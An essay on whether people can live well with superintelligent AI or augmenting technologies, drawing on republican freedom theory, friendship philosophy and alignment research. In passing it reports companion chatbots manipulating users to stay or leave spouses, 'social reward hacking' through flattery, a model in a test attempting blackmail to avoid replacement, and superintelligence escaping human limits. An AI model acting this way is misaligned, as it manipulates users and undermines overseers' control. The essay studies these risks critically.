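# Can humans have stable, healthy relationships with superintelligent AI or with technologies that augment them?

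## What the question asks and what can count as evidence

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term this way in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and his definition is still the usual one. Augmentation is technology that extends a person's abilities beyond what they would otherwise have, such as glasses or a brain electrode. The question is whether people could live well over the long term with a machine that outperforms them at nearly everything, or with a device that has become part of how they think, move or feel. Answering it draws on philosophy, psychology, computer science and medicine, and it is hard to research because superintelligence does not exist yet.

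### Superintelligence, and how near it is

Bostrom's wording leaves the size of the gap open. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) roughly define a superintelligence as a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would finish in a tenth of the time or less. They fix the date because better tools make people more capable, which raises the human standard. Without a fixed date, humans could in the extreme case match a superintelligence by building one and giving it the problem. Their definition excludes AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each is superhuman in only one domain. They call the lower level artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system at about the median human level on most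 cognitive tasks. Others use that term more loosely, and its meaning has shifted as its use has spread beyond technical papers, as Musser notes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

In late 2026 AI is superhuman on some tests, but nobody has shown a system that is superhuman in every area. The most striking result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, developed the proof with the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November. It fills some 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check every step, and the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The mathematician James Maynard remarks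 in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understands it. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has announced that superintelligence "is arriving", though he still sees gaps in know-how in particular fields, "plumbing" and experimentation, as Raj (2026) reports in *Superintelligence is arriving*. Wang's company is trying to build superintelligence, and other assessments are more cautious. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written before the proof, describes systems that solve advanced problems in science but still make basic errors in multi-step projects, according to Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence*. Any claim that superintelligence has arrived is also hard to settle because there is no agreed technical threshold for it. Genewein and colleagues' description of AI as superhuman in many respects but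 not yet general enough still seems right.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also treats superintelligence as a future development. On 30 November its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, called for limits on how capable it may become relative to people. They do not think alignment, the degree to which an AI's goals match the interests or values of the people it affects, would be enough. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports their argument that even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. If the gap in ability between people and machines is what matters, augmenting people is one way to narrow it. But augmentation may not keep pace with AI. Genewein and colleagues point out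 that more computing power gives a digital system faster processing, a larger working memory and more copies of itself, and that people gain much less from it. As Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should lie or who would check that companies respect it.

### Three forms of augmentation

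An outside aid is something a person uses or wears, such as a notebook, a powered exoskeleton or an AI assistant on a phone. An implant sits inside the body. The kind that most directly involves the mind is the brain-computer interface, which reads or stimulates brain activity and links it to a computer. Biological change alters the body itself, for instance through drugs or gene editing.

These technologies differ in how easily a person can undo them. Anyone can put down a phone, but removing an implant takes surgery, and an edited gene may be there for life. The harder a technology is to undo, the less control its maker tends to keep over it. A company can alter its assistant overnight, and it may be able to reprogram an implant or stop supporting it, but it can't switch off a gene that a doctor has already edited. A person taking a drug that needs a new prescription every month, by contrast,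 still depends on others to supply it.

The line between augmentation and superintelligence is also blurry. An AI assistant is an external aid that behaves like a person. A superintelligence need not be a machine. The entry on superintelligence at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, includes biological superintelligence, which might come from genetic engineering or other modifications of humans.

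It may sound strange to speak of a relationship with an implant. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, reserve the idea for technologies that people perceive as social agents. People perceive a machine this way when it gives social cues, such as a greeting or a joke, and seems to be the source of what it communicates rather than only a channel, as a telephone is. Heavy use is not enough, so Kirk and colleagues class the mobile phone as a mediator in relationships, not a participant, even though people in Britain spend almost five hours a day on theirs. They add that whether the AI feels anything in return hardly matters for the user's well-being, because the relationship gets its significance from the user's perception of it.

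That seems the right place to draw the line for companionship, but it is too narrow for deciding whether an arrangement is good for someone. The features that Kirk and colleagues themselves take from the social psychology of close relationships suggest why, because a device can have them without being a person. Each party's behaviour affects what happens to the other, replacing either one would change the character of the relationship, and past exchanges shape later ones. An implant that clinicians have spent months tuning to one patient's brain, and that adjusts itself to what it records there, has all of these features to some degree, and it would be harder to replace than a chatbot. The patient relies on it and may come to see it as part of who they are. Whoever controls its software and spare parts has power over the patient, so the relationship with the device is also a relationship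 with a company.

### What would make such a relationship healthy and stable

A healthy relationship leaves the person better off, with their own judgement, their skills and their ties to other people intact. A stable one stays good for the person when the machine's power, its owner or the circumstances change. Mere duration is no sign of either, since people stay in bad arrangements for decades. Four questions make the two definitions usable on a study or an argument:

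- Does the person end up better off?
- Do they keep their own judgement?
- Can they refuse or leave?
- Does the arrangement survive a change in power or ownership?

Whether someone is "better off" depends on the alternative. A chatbot might be better for a widower than an evening alone but worse than a visit from a friend. The comparison also needs a standard. Kirk and colleagues take theirs from Basic Psychological Needs Theory, part of the self-determination theory of the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci. The theory holds that well-being depends on three needs. Autonomy is forming one's own judgements and acting on one's own values; Kirk and colleagues contrast choices that are authentically a person's own with choices that someone else's agency brings about. Competence is the experience of mastering a task or domain, and relatedness is the experience of belonging and connection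 with others. These needs correspond closely to the judgement, skills and ties in the definition of health, and they give researchers something to look for besides user satisfaction. Nobody can yet test whether a person with a much altered brain would have the same needs.

Satisfaction is a poor guide because, as Kirk and colleagues explain, a long relationship with an AI can change both what people want and how they judge whether they are getting it. In alignment work, developers usually specify or demonstrate what people want, and then people judge whether the system delivers it. This procedure assumes that the wants are stable and come from outside the interaction. Kirk and colleagues therefore propose socioaffective alignment, which means aligning an AI with human goals while accounting for how the system and the user's social and psychological life influence each other. They fear "social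 reward hacking", in which a system trained to get long conversations or high ratings may do so through flattery and emotional pressure, harming the user's long-term well-being. This can happen without the user or the developer intending it. For example, some companion chatbots, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support, have tried to dissuade users from deleting the app. Those chatbots fail on the question about leaving, whatever ratings users gave them.

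They focus on the individual user and the AI, and leave markets, institutions and law to what they call the sociotechnical side of alignment. A service could therefore meet all three of a person's needs the day before the company sells it to a worse owner, so the test also needs its question about ownership.

### Three dilemmas

Kirk and colleagues set out three dilemmas that arise within a single user, where one thing the person wants or needs pulls against another.

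An assistant can serve what its user wants now or what will be good for them later. This choice reflects an old dispute between hedonic accounts of well-being, which are based on pleasure, and eudaimonic accounts, which are based on meaning. If the assistant writes every difficult letter, the user has the letter and perhaps some sense of having managed it. But competence includes the ability to change one's own behaviour and surroundings, and that ability may weaken with disuse. Kirk and colleagues mention friction by design as one remedy, in which small obstacles nudge people away from AI help so that they keep their own capacities. But a machine that withholds help for the user's own good has started to make decisions for them. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that the system could persuade the user with sound arguments and evidence, if the user seeks it. That condition protects autonomy,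 but it means that persuasion offers little to someone who has stopped wanting to do anything unaided.

The next dilemma is about autonomy, or where a person's own choices end and the system's influence begins. An assistant that knows somebody well could guard their attention and help them choose when there is too much to read. It could also steer them, since people take advice more readily from those they feel close and similar to. Not all such influence is objectionable. Few people would object to a friend talking someone into taking up running, though that changes the person's preferences too. Kirk and colleagues admit that legitimate change is hard to tell from undue influence in practice, and they give no rule for doing so. They want systems to help users notice patterns in the relationship that the users would reject on reflection. This is a sensible check, but a weaker one if the user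 reflects with the same assistant.

AI companionship can also conflict with human relationships. A companion chatbot can ease loneliness and so meet part of the need for relatedness, but it can also damage human ties. Chatbots have told people to leave their wives, for example. The harm can also be gradual, since someone who grows used to a partner without needs or objections may lose the ability to handle compromise and conflict. Kirk and colleagues note that loneliness and poor relationships often come before strong attachment to an AI. This could start a cycle in which people turn to AI because they lack human company, and then
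 have even less of it. It also means that if researchers find that heavy users are lonely, the loneliness may have come first.

### Reliance, dependence and domination

Suppose a woman consults an AI assistant on every decision, from what to cook to whether to take a job in another city, and the service fails. If she can still make these decisions herself and loses only an hour, she relies on the assistant. If she cannot decide anything, or is in real distress, she depends on it, meaning she needs it so much that losing it does her serious harm. She may use it equally often in both cases, so counting her messages would not distinguish reliance from dependence.

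Domination means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, and here the power in question is that of the company behind the assistant. If the company can change what the assistant recommends, triple the price or close the woman's account, and no law, contract or competitor restrains it, then it dominates her even if it never does any of these things and the advice is excellent. Dependence makes her position worse because she can no longer credibly threaten to leave. But dependence and domination can each occur without the other. Diabetics depend completely on insulin, but where the law secures the supply, no manufacturer dominates them. And a company that holds years of the woman's private messages may have power over her even if she could do without its advice.

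Her autonomy depends on how she uses the assistant. She can have it lay out the considerations and still weigh them herself, but if she does whatever it recommends, she has given up her own judgement, even if the service never fails and the law limits what its owner can do.

### The kinds of evidence

Philosophical arguments can show what would follow if a superintelligence were kind, or if a person became part machine, but their conclusions are only as reliable as their premises. Formal models can show when cooperation between unequal parties would last, given assumptions about what each side gains. Randomised experiments, including those on attachment, can establish that a chatbot caused a change in its users, but they use present AI, usually for a short time. Kirk and colleagues point out that much of what scientists know about how people respond to computers comes from single-session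 experiments, which are a weak basis for conclusions about a relationship. Surveys and conversation records cover longer periods of ordinary life, but users choose how much to use the AI, which makes it harder to establish what the AI caused. When a company withdraws or alters an AI companion, researchers can see how this affects people who were attached to it.

Two kinds of evidence come closer to the extremes in the question. Machines already outperform people in some games and professional tasks, so researchers can observe what happens to human skill and judgement when people work or play alongside them. Patients with brain implants depend physically on a device and its maker, although the device isn't more intelligent than they are. Opinion surveys record what people expect and would accept, but people may be wrong about how they would live with something they have never encountered.

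Alpöge's proof is an unusually clear case of someone working with a machine that surpassed him. By his own account, he steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics, International Business Times reports. Others could trust the result because independent programs had checked it line by line. The woman who wonders whether to take the job has no such way to check the answer she gets, and most questions people would want to ask a superintelligence are more like hers than his. Claude's superiority was also confined to one field. All the other evidence is at least as limited, because none of it comes from observing a general superintelligence. Applying any of these findings to the question therefore requires an argument that the relevant facts would stay the same if the machine became far more capable.

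## Arguments about freedom under a benevolent superintelligence

Much of the debate about superintelligence concerns how to make it benevolent. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, said that if people were lucky, the machines might decide to keep them as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be a disaster however kind the owner, because pets are not free.

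Luck (2024), who disagrees with Sparrow, uses an analogy with flying in *Freedom, AI and God* to explain why the best case matters. People fly even though planes sometimes crash, because planes normally arrive safely. If the best outcome passengers could hope for were a hijacking that everyone survived, they would stay home whatever the odds, provided staying home was no worse.

### Sparrow's argument

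In steps, much as Luck sets it out, the argument runs:

1. People should want to be free.
2. People are free only if nobody dominates them.
3. An agent dominates people if it can interfere in their choices at will and they cannot check it.
4. A superintelligence could interfere in people's choices at will, and they could not check it, however friendly it was.
5. So people should not want even a friendly superintelligence to exist.

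Sparrow says he struggles to form an opinion on whether superintelligence is a real prospect. But he thinks that anyone who believes it is a real prospect should reconsider AI research itself, and that working out how to make AI friendly is a distraction.

Sparrow's idea of domination comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that Philip Pettit has done most to revive. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) traces it to Rome, where a slave depended on the will of a master, the *dominus*, no matter how much latitude the master gave him. Sparrow adopts the three conditions for dominating power that Pettit set out in his 1997 book *Republicanism*. The powerful party must be able to interfere, to do so on an arbitrary basis, and to do so in choices that the other party would otherwise be in a position to make.

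Besides force, Pettit counts as interference attaching a penalty to an option, deceiving or manipulating people about their options, and making credible threats. Power is "arbitrary" if it is unchecked, even when the person who holds it is gentle. The choices that matter most are the basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and managing one's own affairs. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets him say what he likes at election time. The worker has latitude but not liberty, because he speaks with the employer's permission.

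For Pettit, interference does not dominate people who control it. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) illustrates this with a man who wants to drink less, so he gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise to return it only at a day's notice. She restricts his choices, but on terms he set. She would dominate him if she made him wait because she thought it best for him, and not because he had asked her to. Pettit can therefore accept laws, which also interfere with people, because they do not dominate citizens who control the state that makes them.

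For Pettit, this control depends on whether people can effectively contest a decision that ignores their interests or ideas. In Sparrow's phrase, power must be "hostage to reason". A government has to justify its actions in terms citizens accept, and if they remain unconvinced they must be able to stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. Sparrow thinks people could not do this to a superintelligence. They might struggle to contest its decisions even before it came to force. *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that theories of government have always presumed that rulers and the people they govern have comparable minds. A citizen can contest a tax because she can follow the reasons for it. If nobody could follow a machine's reasons, people could still object to its decisions, but they would find it hard to tell whether their objections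 were sound.

Under Pettit's rough "eyeball test", people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without having reason for fear or deference because of the other's power to interfere. Sparrow argues that people would have a strong incentive to pander to an AI, as dogs work to please the owners who feed them. But Sparrow treats the test partly as a measure of how people feel about their position, and that measure would fail if the machine was good at keeping them content. Pettit's latest version depends on whether people have reason to be afraid or deferential, because a timid citizen may cower before a neighbour who cannot interfere with him, and a brave slave may fear nothing. On that version, people who loved and trusted their superintelligence would still fail the test if it could do as it liked with them.

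### An AI that only serves, or cannot want to harm

An AI might be able to serve people without ruling them, by asking what they want and carrying it out, like a civil service with no policies of its own. Sparrow grants that AI can help people in this way, but he thinks a superintelligence could still stop taking instructions, so people would give the orders only as long as it chose to follow them. He relies on what he calls an article of faith in the literature on superintelligence, that such a system could use its intelligence to thwart human attempts to limit its power.

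A theory of freedom cannot establish that, because the claim concerns how a machine that nobody has built would behave and what people could do about it. OpenAI's leaders have called for limits on capability. If those limits held, people might keep an effective check on their machines, in which case Sparrow's argument would not apply. The theory can settle what such limits would have to achieve. People would need to be able to stop the machine if it disobeyed, because reliable obedience alone would not make them free.

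Another proposal is to build an AI that cannot want to harm people. Sparrow distinguishes this from an AI that could want to harm people but never will. He thinks people would remain at the mercy of the second kind, because it could still harm them if it wanted to, though he admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. Freedom would require a machine that could not act against people's interests. He doubts that anybody could impose this on a superintelligence, and he wonders whether something with hard-wired desires would be an agent at all. Locking in its motives would also raise the risk that its fixed idea of people's interests would come to differ from their own.

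The point about agency is weak. Luck observes that decent people cannot want to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this diminishes their agency. Pettit's theory also allows for an AI that cannot want to harm people. He does not count a powerful person's scruples as protection, since she could drop them, but Simpson notes that he makes an exception for inner obstacles that disable a person, as a phobia does. By that standard, an AI with a disabling inability to harm people would not dominate them. But it would be hard to know that one had built such an AI. An inability to want harm could look the same for years as a settled habit of not wanting it, and whoever built in the inability might be able to remove it.

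### Whether it is enough to be left alone

Sparrow's conclusion also fails if Pettit is wrong about freedom. On the negative liberty view, people are free if nobody actually stops them from doing what they want, so they would be free under a superintelligence that left them alone.

Sparrow replies that this view hides what unequal power does to people. He says many women and many employees know what it is like to live around someone who can interfere in their lives on a whim, and how much effort goes into anticipating that person's wishes. He also suspects that writers on friendly AI favour negative liberty because it doesn't challenge the power of the wealthy technology investors who fund organisations in the field. Even if he is right about these motives, the view could still be true.

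The better argument for negative liberty is that possible interference is everywhere, so if a constraint counts however improbable it is, unfreedom is everywhere. Carter and Shnayderman (2019) make this argument in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”* against a theory inspired by republicanism. Defenders of negative liberty can still account for risk by considering how likely others are to leave a person alone over time.

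Simpson mentions the philosopher Matthew Kramer's thought experiment about a gentle giant with overwhelming power who lives as a recluse, foraging and meditating. Kramer thinks the giant dominates people without making them less free. Simpson does not think the example makes republican freedom impossible. Simpson's reasons are that no such giants exist and that, if they did, a state might protect people from them, as in Lilliput. A friendly superintelligence would be such a giant, and on Sparrow's assumptions no state could protect people from it.

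Simpson warns that this debate could end in a standoff over terminology. For someone deciding whether to live with such a machine, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Those who count only probable interference have to estimate how a machine cleverer than its examiners will behave for decades. Without a check on the machine, they can rely only on that estimate, so they too have a reason to want a check.

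Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence might make people less free and asks whether that would be so bad. He applies Sparrow's argument to God, who, like the machine, could interfere at will and could not be overthrown. Anyone the argument convinces should apparently hope that God does not exist. Luck suggests that those who find this hard to accept should give up the idea that people ought to want as much freedom as possible.

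Luck imagines a humanity that has grown decadent and fearful and sets out to attack every civilisation that has, or will soon have, a superintelligence. An AI that could overrule people would stop them, but one that could never act against their interests would not. Luck thinks the future with the dominating AI is plainly better. He therefore recommends "optimal" freedom, meaning as much freedom as is compatible with someone being able to step in when it is right to do so. He draws an everyday precedent from parenting, citing the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that removing all of parents' power over their children would deprive the children of care and intimacy that matter more.

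Luck does not claim that adults are like children, and he isn't confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have such power. The analogy with God is weakest on this point, because in the philosophical conception of God that Luck uses, perfect goodness follows from God's nature, whereas the makers of a machine would have to show that it was good. Parents' power also normally fades as their children grow up, but people might never grow up under a superintelligence, even a motherly one of the kind that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has proposed. Still, Luck's view is close to Sparrow's. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. Both philosophers think that people would be giving up freedom, and they disagree mainly about how often that could be worthwhile.

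### Simpson's coalitions

Simpson objects that nobody could meet Pettit's standard even in a world without AI. He imagines a slave with three masters. None of them can coerce him alone, but any two together could. All three are benevolent and do not intend to join forces. Simpson argues that, on Pettit's principles, the slave is still unfree because he does what he wants only with their joint permission.

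Simpson thinks that everyone who lives among other people is in this position. In rural India, within living memory, people lynched Dalits, who rank lowest in the caste system, for taking water from a communal well. Simpson imagines a village where everyone has come to reject caste. A Dalit there can pump water without fear, but only his neighbours' convictions prevent them from attacking him together, and Pettit doesn't count convictions as protection. Pettit also can't easily say that a loose crowd has no real power, because in his theory the people's capacity to resist together keeps the state in check. If they can bring down a government, Simpson reasons, they can also crush any one person. He concludes that freedom must be compatible with relying on other people's virtue.

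If so, a friendly superintelligence looks less threatening to freedom. A villager who can be free because his neighbours are decent might also be free under a decent superintelligence. Sparrow's article does not address Simpson's objection.

Pettit and the political theorist Frank Lovett have replied to it by distinguishing people who might one day form a gang from people who are ready to act as one (Lovett and Pettit 2019, *Preserving Republican Freedom*). In one example, a woman jogs through a park every evening, and any two of her neighbours could overpower her. Even if two of them want to, they can't do it together unless each knows that the other wants to and they have a plan, and asking around is risky in a healthy society. So they do not dominate her. But if all the white customers in a café in the American South in the early twentieth century knew that the others would help to throw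 out a Black customer, they dominated him even if they let him drink his coffee.

Philosophers still disagree about whether this reply rescues Pettit's standard. In *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, Moen (2023) thinks republican freedom might be possible, but that its requirement of protection is too vague for a definitive verdict.

The reply doesn't help the case for a friendly superintelligence. The jogger is protected because her attackers would have to find each other and agree on a plan, which a single machine wouldn't have to do. Even if Simpson is right, a machine differs from a village because the members of any human coalition are themselves vulnerable to other coalitions. Simpson quotes Thomas Hobbes's remark that the weakest person can kill the strongest by conspiring with others, and he adds that this applies to kings and generals too. It would not apply to a machine that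 no alliance of people could defeat and against which they had no bargaining power. Simpson gives a good reason to doubt that freedom requires outside checks on everybody, but depending on one unbeatable agent could still be worse than depending on one's neighbours.

### The machine or the company

The superintelligence Sparrow describes has a will of its own. If AI remains a tool, it can't dominate anyone in Pettit's sense, because a dominator has to be an agent that knows of its power. The dominator would then be whoever controls the tool, usually the company that runs it. A company can fill this role because the agent can be collective. Lovett and Pettit describe a corporation as an agent with an enduring will, since its procedures let it pursue the same purposes from one situation to the next.

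*Digital Domination* (2025) makes this case about the algorithms behind digital advertising and social media. These algorithms can influence what users think and do without their knowing, and users have little power over the algorithms. Pettit counts manipulating how people see their options as interference, so a company that can do this at will dominates its users.

How far this domination extends depends on what people use the service for. Lovett and Pettit point out that a corporation usually dominates people only in choices within its line of business, except in "total institutions" such as prisons. A supermarket, for example, may overcharge its customers but has no influence on whom they marry. A company whose assistant advises people on work, money, health and love can dominate them in many more of their choices.

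The design of the assistant could help, up to a point. In *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, Lang (2025) responds to a critic, Queloz, who fears that personal AI advisers could become instruments for manipulating their users "under conditions of unequal power". Lang says that his blueprint for such advisers should rule out interference by third parties if it is honoured. But a company that honours the blueprint voluntarily is like a kind master, because it remains free to stop. Its users need a court, a regulator or a competitor that can make it keep its word.

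Such remedies are at least conceivable for present companies. They might not work against a company with an obedient superintelligence, because the state might be no better able to check that company than to check a machine with its own will. Particular people would then hold the power, which raises a further complaint. Pettit's 2026 paper is a response to the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks the most objectionable thing about unequal power is that it can make one human being the inferior of another. On Kolodny's account, only individual human beings can stand in this relation, so neither a superintelligence nor a corporation could be anyone's superior in his sense, but a few executives who commanded a superintelligence could be. Making the machine obedient would therefore not be enough to make people free, and it might make most of them the inferiors of a few others.

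### Free but unneeded

If people kept an effective check on the machines and their owners, and the machines did nearly everything better than they could, people would be free but might have nothing to do that mattered.

Iain M. Banks imagined a life of this kind in his Culture novels, a science-fiction series that began in 1987 with *Consider Phlebas*, according to Strange Horizons (2014). *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks*, in The New Atlantis, describes how the Minds, artificial intelligences of almost unlimited power, govern the Culture's worlds. The Culture has no money because it has plenty of everything. People generally live for around four hundred years in perfect health, and glands in their brains release euphoric drugs on command. Banks writes that the one desire the Culture cannot satisfy from within is "the urge not to feel useless", so it does good works by intervening in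 less advanced civilisations.

In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that the Minds are the problem with the Culture. He compares it with C. S. Lewis's Narnia, where four children help Aslan defeat a witch he could have defeated alone. The Minds have likewise become the main characters, while people still "need to be needed". In his view, good works don't meet that need, because a Mind could do them better and faster, and giving people small roles to make them feel useful would be a pretence. Relieving suffering also stops giving life a purpose once nobody is left to rescue.

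Yudkowsky would rather keep superintelligences off people's "playing field", or give any new human-level minds emotions that let them live happily while overshadowed. He would also like existing people to become more intelligent over time until they were Minds themselves. One reader objected that people would want to grow at different speeds, so somebody would get far ahead and make everyone else's efforts unnecessary again. A superintelligence that stayed out of people's way might also still be able to return whenever it chose, so even if keeping it away stopped people from being useless, it would not free them from domination.

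Bostrom takes up the same worry in *Deep Utopia* (2024). *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains how he contrasts the "shallow" utopias of earlier writers, which still have scarcity or illness but handle them better, with a deep utopia, where those problems are gone. Bostrom calls such a society "post-instrumental". In it an AI could do almost anything better than a person could, including the things people do to enrich their own lives, according to *Review of Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia* (2024), in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. People could therefore lose their reasons for activities outside work as well as their jobs. For example, a retired teacher may go running to stay healthy and take Italian lessons to talk to her son-in-law's family. If a pill kept her fit and a device gave her fluent Italian overnight, she would lose her reasons for both. Part of Bostrom's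 answer is a culture of leisure that teaches people to enjoy games, art, nature and conversation.

One reply is that people can choose a difficulty for its own sake, as they do in games. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but then she wouldn't be playing golf. It doesn't matter to her that a machine could place the ball more accurately, just as chess players still compete even though computers can beat them all. The teacher could still run a race or learn Italian the slow way because she enjoys it.

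Yudkowsky argues that the Culture's games, though enormously complex, have no lasting consequences and are not part of the story of a person's life. This seems too dismissive, because people make friends and enemies through games, and some organise their whole lives around a sport. Many activities outside games also depend on who does them. A father's speech at his daughter's wedding matters because he gives it, even if a machine might give a better one. People can be needed without being the best at anything, as long as others want things from them in particular. But this would not replace every purpose that disappeared, such as that of a doctor who loved her work because patients would have died without her.

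An argument of this kind can show that people could have a purpose without being useful in the ordinary sense, but not that most people would find one, or that they would keep doing something the hard way when an easier way was always available. One participant in the discussion of the forum post *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* suggests that people who defer to a superintelligence may never learn to control their short-term urges, which they would need to do to keep refusing its help.

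## Arguments about friendship, love and care between unequals

Young children live entirely in their parents' power, and many are happy and loved. People living with a superintelligence might likewise have its friendship or care even if they had less freedom than they wanted. That depends on how unequal two parties can be and still be friends, and on whether a machine can care about anyone.

### Aristotle's limit

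Many philosophers still start from Aristotle's account of friendship in Book VIII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He distinguishes friendships based on usefulness, on pleasure and on good character, and regards the last kind as complete. Friends wish each other well, and each knows that the other does. A person cannot be friends with wine, for example, because he may hope that it keeps, but only so that he can drink it, and it cannot wish him well in return. Friends also need to spend their lives together. Aristotle says in Book IX that for human beings this means sharing conversation and thought, and not just feeding in the same place as cattle do.

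Friends are usually equals, but Aristotle allows for friendship between parents and children or rulers and subjects. The better or more useful party should then receive proportionately more love than he gives, which restores a kind of equality. But if the gap in virtue, wealth or anything else becomes very wide, the two are no longer friends and do not expect to be. His clearest example is the gods, who surpass people in every good thing. He admits that nobody can say exactly where the limit is. He also asks whether people can wish their friends the greatest goods, such as becoming a god, since they would then lose the friend. Someone whose husband planned to make himself vastly more intelligent could ask the same question.

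An AI could easily share a life with someone in Aristotle's sense, because it can talk with them every day for years. Mutual goodwill is harder to achieve. Today's chatbots are close enough to people in ability, but it is doubtful whether they wish for anything, including another's good. A superintelligence might have goodwill, but it could be as far above people as Aristotle's gods. If goodwill takes a more advanced mind than present AI has, machines might acquire it only when they are too far above people for friendship.

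It is also unclear what people could give in return. Aristotle thinks that people who cannot repay benefactors such as parents and gods in kind can repay them with honour. A superintelligence might have no use for honour, and one that craved people's admiration would be worrying.

### Whether good intentions are enough

Munn and Weijers (2023) argue in *Can we be friends with AI?* that philosophers pay too much attention to Aristotle's highest kind of friendship, which few people are virtuous enough to have. They define friendship as a relationship in which both parties have positive intentions toward each other and a clear majority of their interactions are rewarding. On this definition, two children who like playing together are friends, but a con artist and his victim are not, even if he feels bad about the con. They conclude that valuable friendships with AI are possible in principle,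 and that some people probably have them already.

Munn and Weijers respond to the objection that people and AI are too unequal to be friends by pointing out that people with severe intellectual disabilities have real and valuable friendships with people without such disabilities. They doubt that anyone can explain why the gap between a person and an AI is different. But two people of very different abilities still share most human needs, each can hurt or disappoint the other, and relatives and the law can protect the weaker friend. None of this is guaranteed between a person and a superintelligence. Munn and Weijers add that AI will plausibly soon be at least people's equal in knowledge and in understanding emotions. That answers the objection that AI is too limited to be a friend, but not the objection that a superintelligence would be too far ahead of us.

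They also claim that people could be surer of an AI's good intentions than of a human friend's, because programmers can leave out conflicting motives. This seems wrong about present AI, because developers train a model on large amounts of data and do not write its motives line by line. In *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive*, Egan mentions a test in which a model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. Their evidence that users find the interactions rewarding is also weak. They point out that people have paid for the same chatbot for years, but people also keep paying for things they cannot give up.

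### Performing care and having it

The psychologist Sherry Turkle has long objected that machines perform care without having it. A robot that says comforting things to a woman whose son has died, for example, has never had a loved one to lose. Turkle studied how people respond to programs such as ELIZA, a simple therapy chatbot from the 1960s that mostly repeated users' own words back to them. *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* (Cheong, 2026) recounts her finding that users filled the gaps in the machine's performance with their own meaning and made excuses when it failed, so they were not simply fooled. In her 2011 book *Alone Together*, Turkle worries that people will come to accept such performances as a substitute for someone who cares.

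Munn and Weijers reply that a friend's intentions and behaviour matter more than feelings. People with depersonalisation disorder may be unable to feel affection, yet they understand the value of their friendships and act to keep them. A stoic friend may help someone through grief better than one who is overcome by sympathy. These examples show that care does not require strong emotion, but not that it is possible without any experience, because the stoic friend still has a life that can go well or badly and may have to give something up to help.

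Manzini, Keeling and colleagues argue in *The Code That Binds Us* (2024) that if an AI has no feelings, its user's disappointment, anger or loss of trust cannot hurt it. People restrain one another's behaviour partly through such reactions. An assistant without feelings may be able to exploit its user's emotions, but the user cannot appeal to emotions it doesn't have.

Whether an AI has experiences matters little to people who want practical help from it, since a machine without feelings could be reliable and a conscious one could be cruel. It matters a great deal to people who want to be loved. Suppose a man learns after thirty years of marriage that his wife never felt anything for him and was only acting. He had all the comfort of a good marriage, but most people would say he had missed something he thought he had. Someone who knows their companion is a machine isn't deceived in this way,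 though Turkle's findings suggest they may still feel loved.

Whether an AI companion is conscious would matter most to the AI itself. Cheong notes that a sentient companion might have an interest in continuing to exist, in not suffering and in not having its mind altered by force. A company that built such a companion to be content and unable to leave would have made something like a born servant. If the AI were conscious, that could answer Turkle's objection, but it would raise a new one about how people were treating their friend.

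### Instructing a superintelligence to love people

Love can be more one-sided than friendship, so it might survive greater inequality. Prinzing, in *Friendly superintelligent AI*, proposes giving an AI the final goal of loving humanity before it becomes superintelligent. He wants to avoid what Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, where a machine achieves a goal as worded but not as intended. A machine told to maximise happiness might put electrodes in people's brains and keep them in a permanent stupor. Prinzing expects that a machine told to love people would try to find out what love involves, and would understand it better as its intelligence grew.

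Prinzing means the love between close friends and family members, together with compassion for people in distress. He excludes romantic love and attachment to one particular person. Psychologists have found that people across cultures associate love with trust, caring, honesty, friendship and respect. In one study that Prinzing cites, participants found it contradictory to say that someone loved a person without being invested in her well-being for her own sake. The machine would also have to love everyone equally. If Abe wanted to see Bea destitute, the machine would not help him, because it would love her too. Prinzing suspects that it would withdraw from both if they both demanded that it take sides.

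Prinzing compares this with Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence should do what people would jointly want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Nobody has an example of such idealised wishes, and he doubts they would overlap much beyond basic needs. Loving relationships, by contrast, give a machine plenty of examples to learn from, though imperfect ones. He also thinks a loving machine could act where people disagree, for instance by giving a hermit and a hedge fund manager separate places to live as they like. Love also sets limits that a bare instruction to promote well-being does not, since someone who killed a healthy man to save five others with his organs could not plausibly claim to have loved him.

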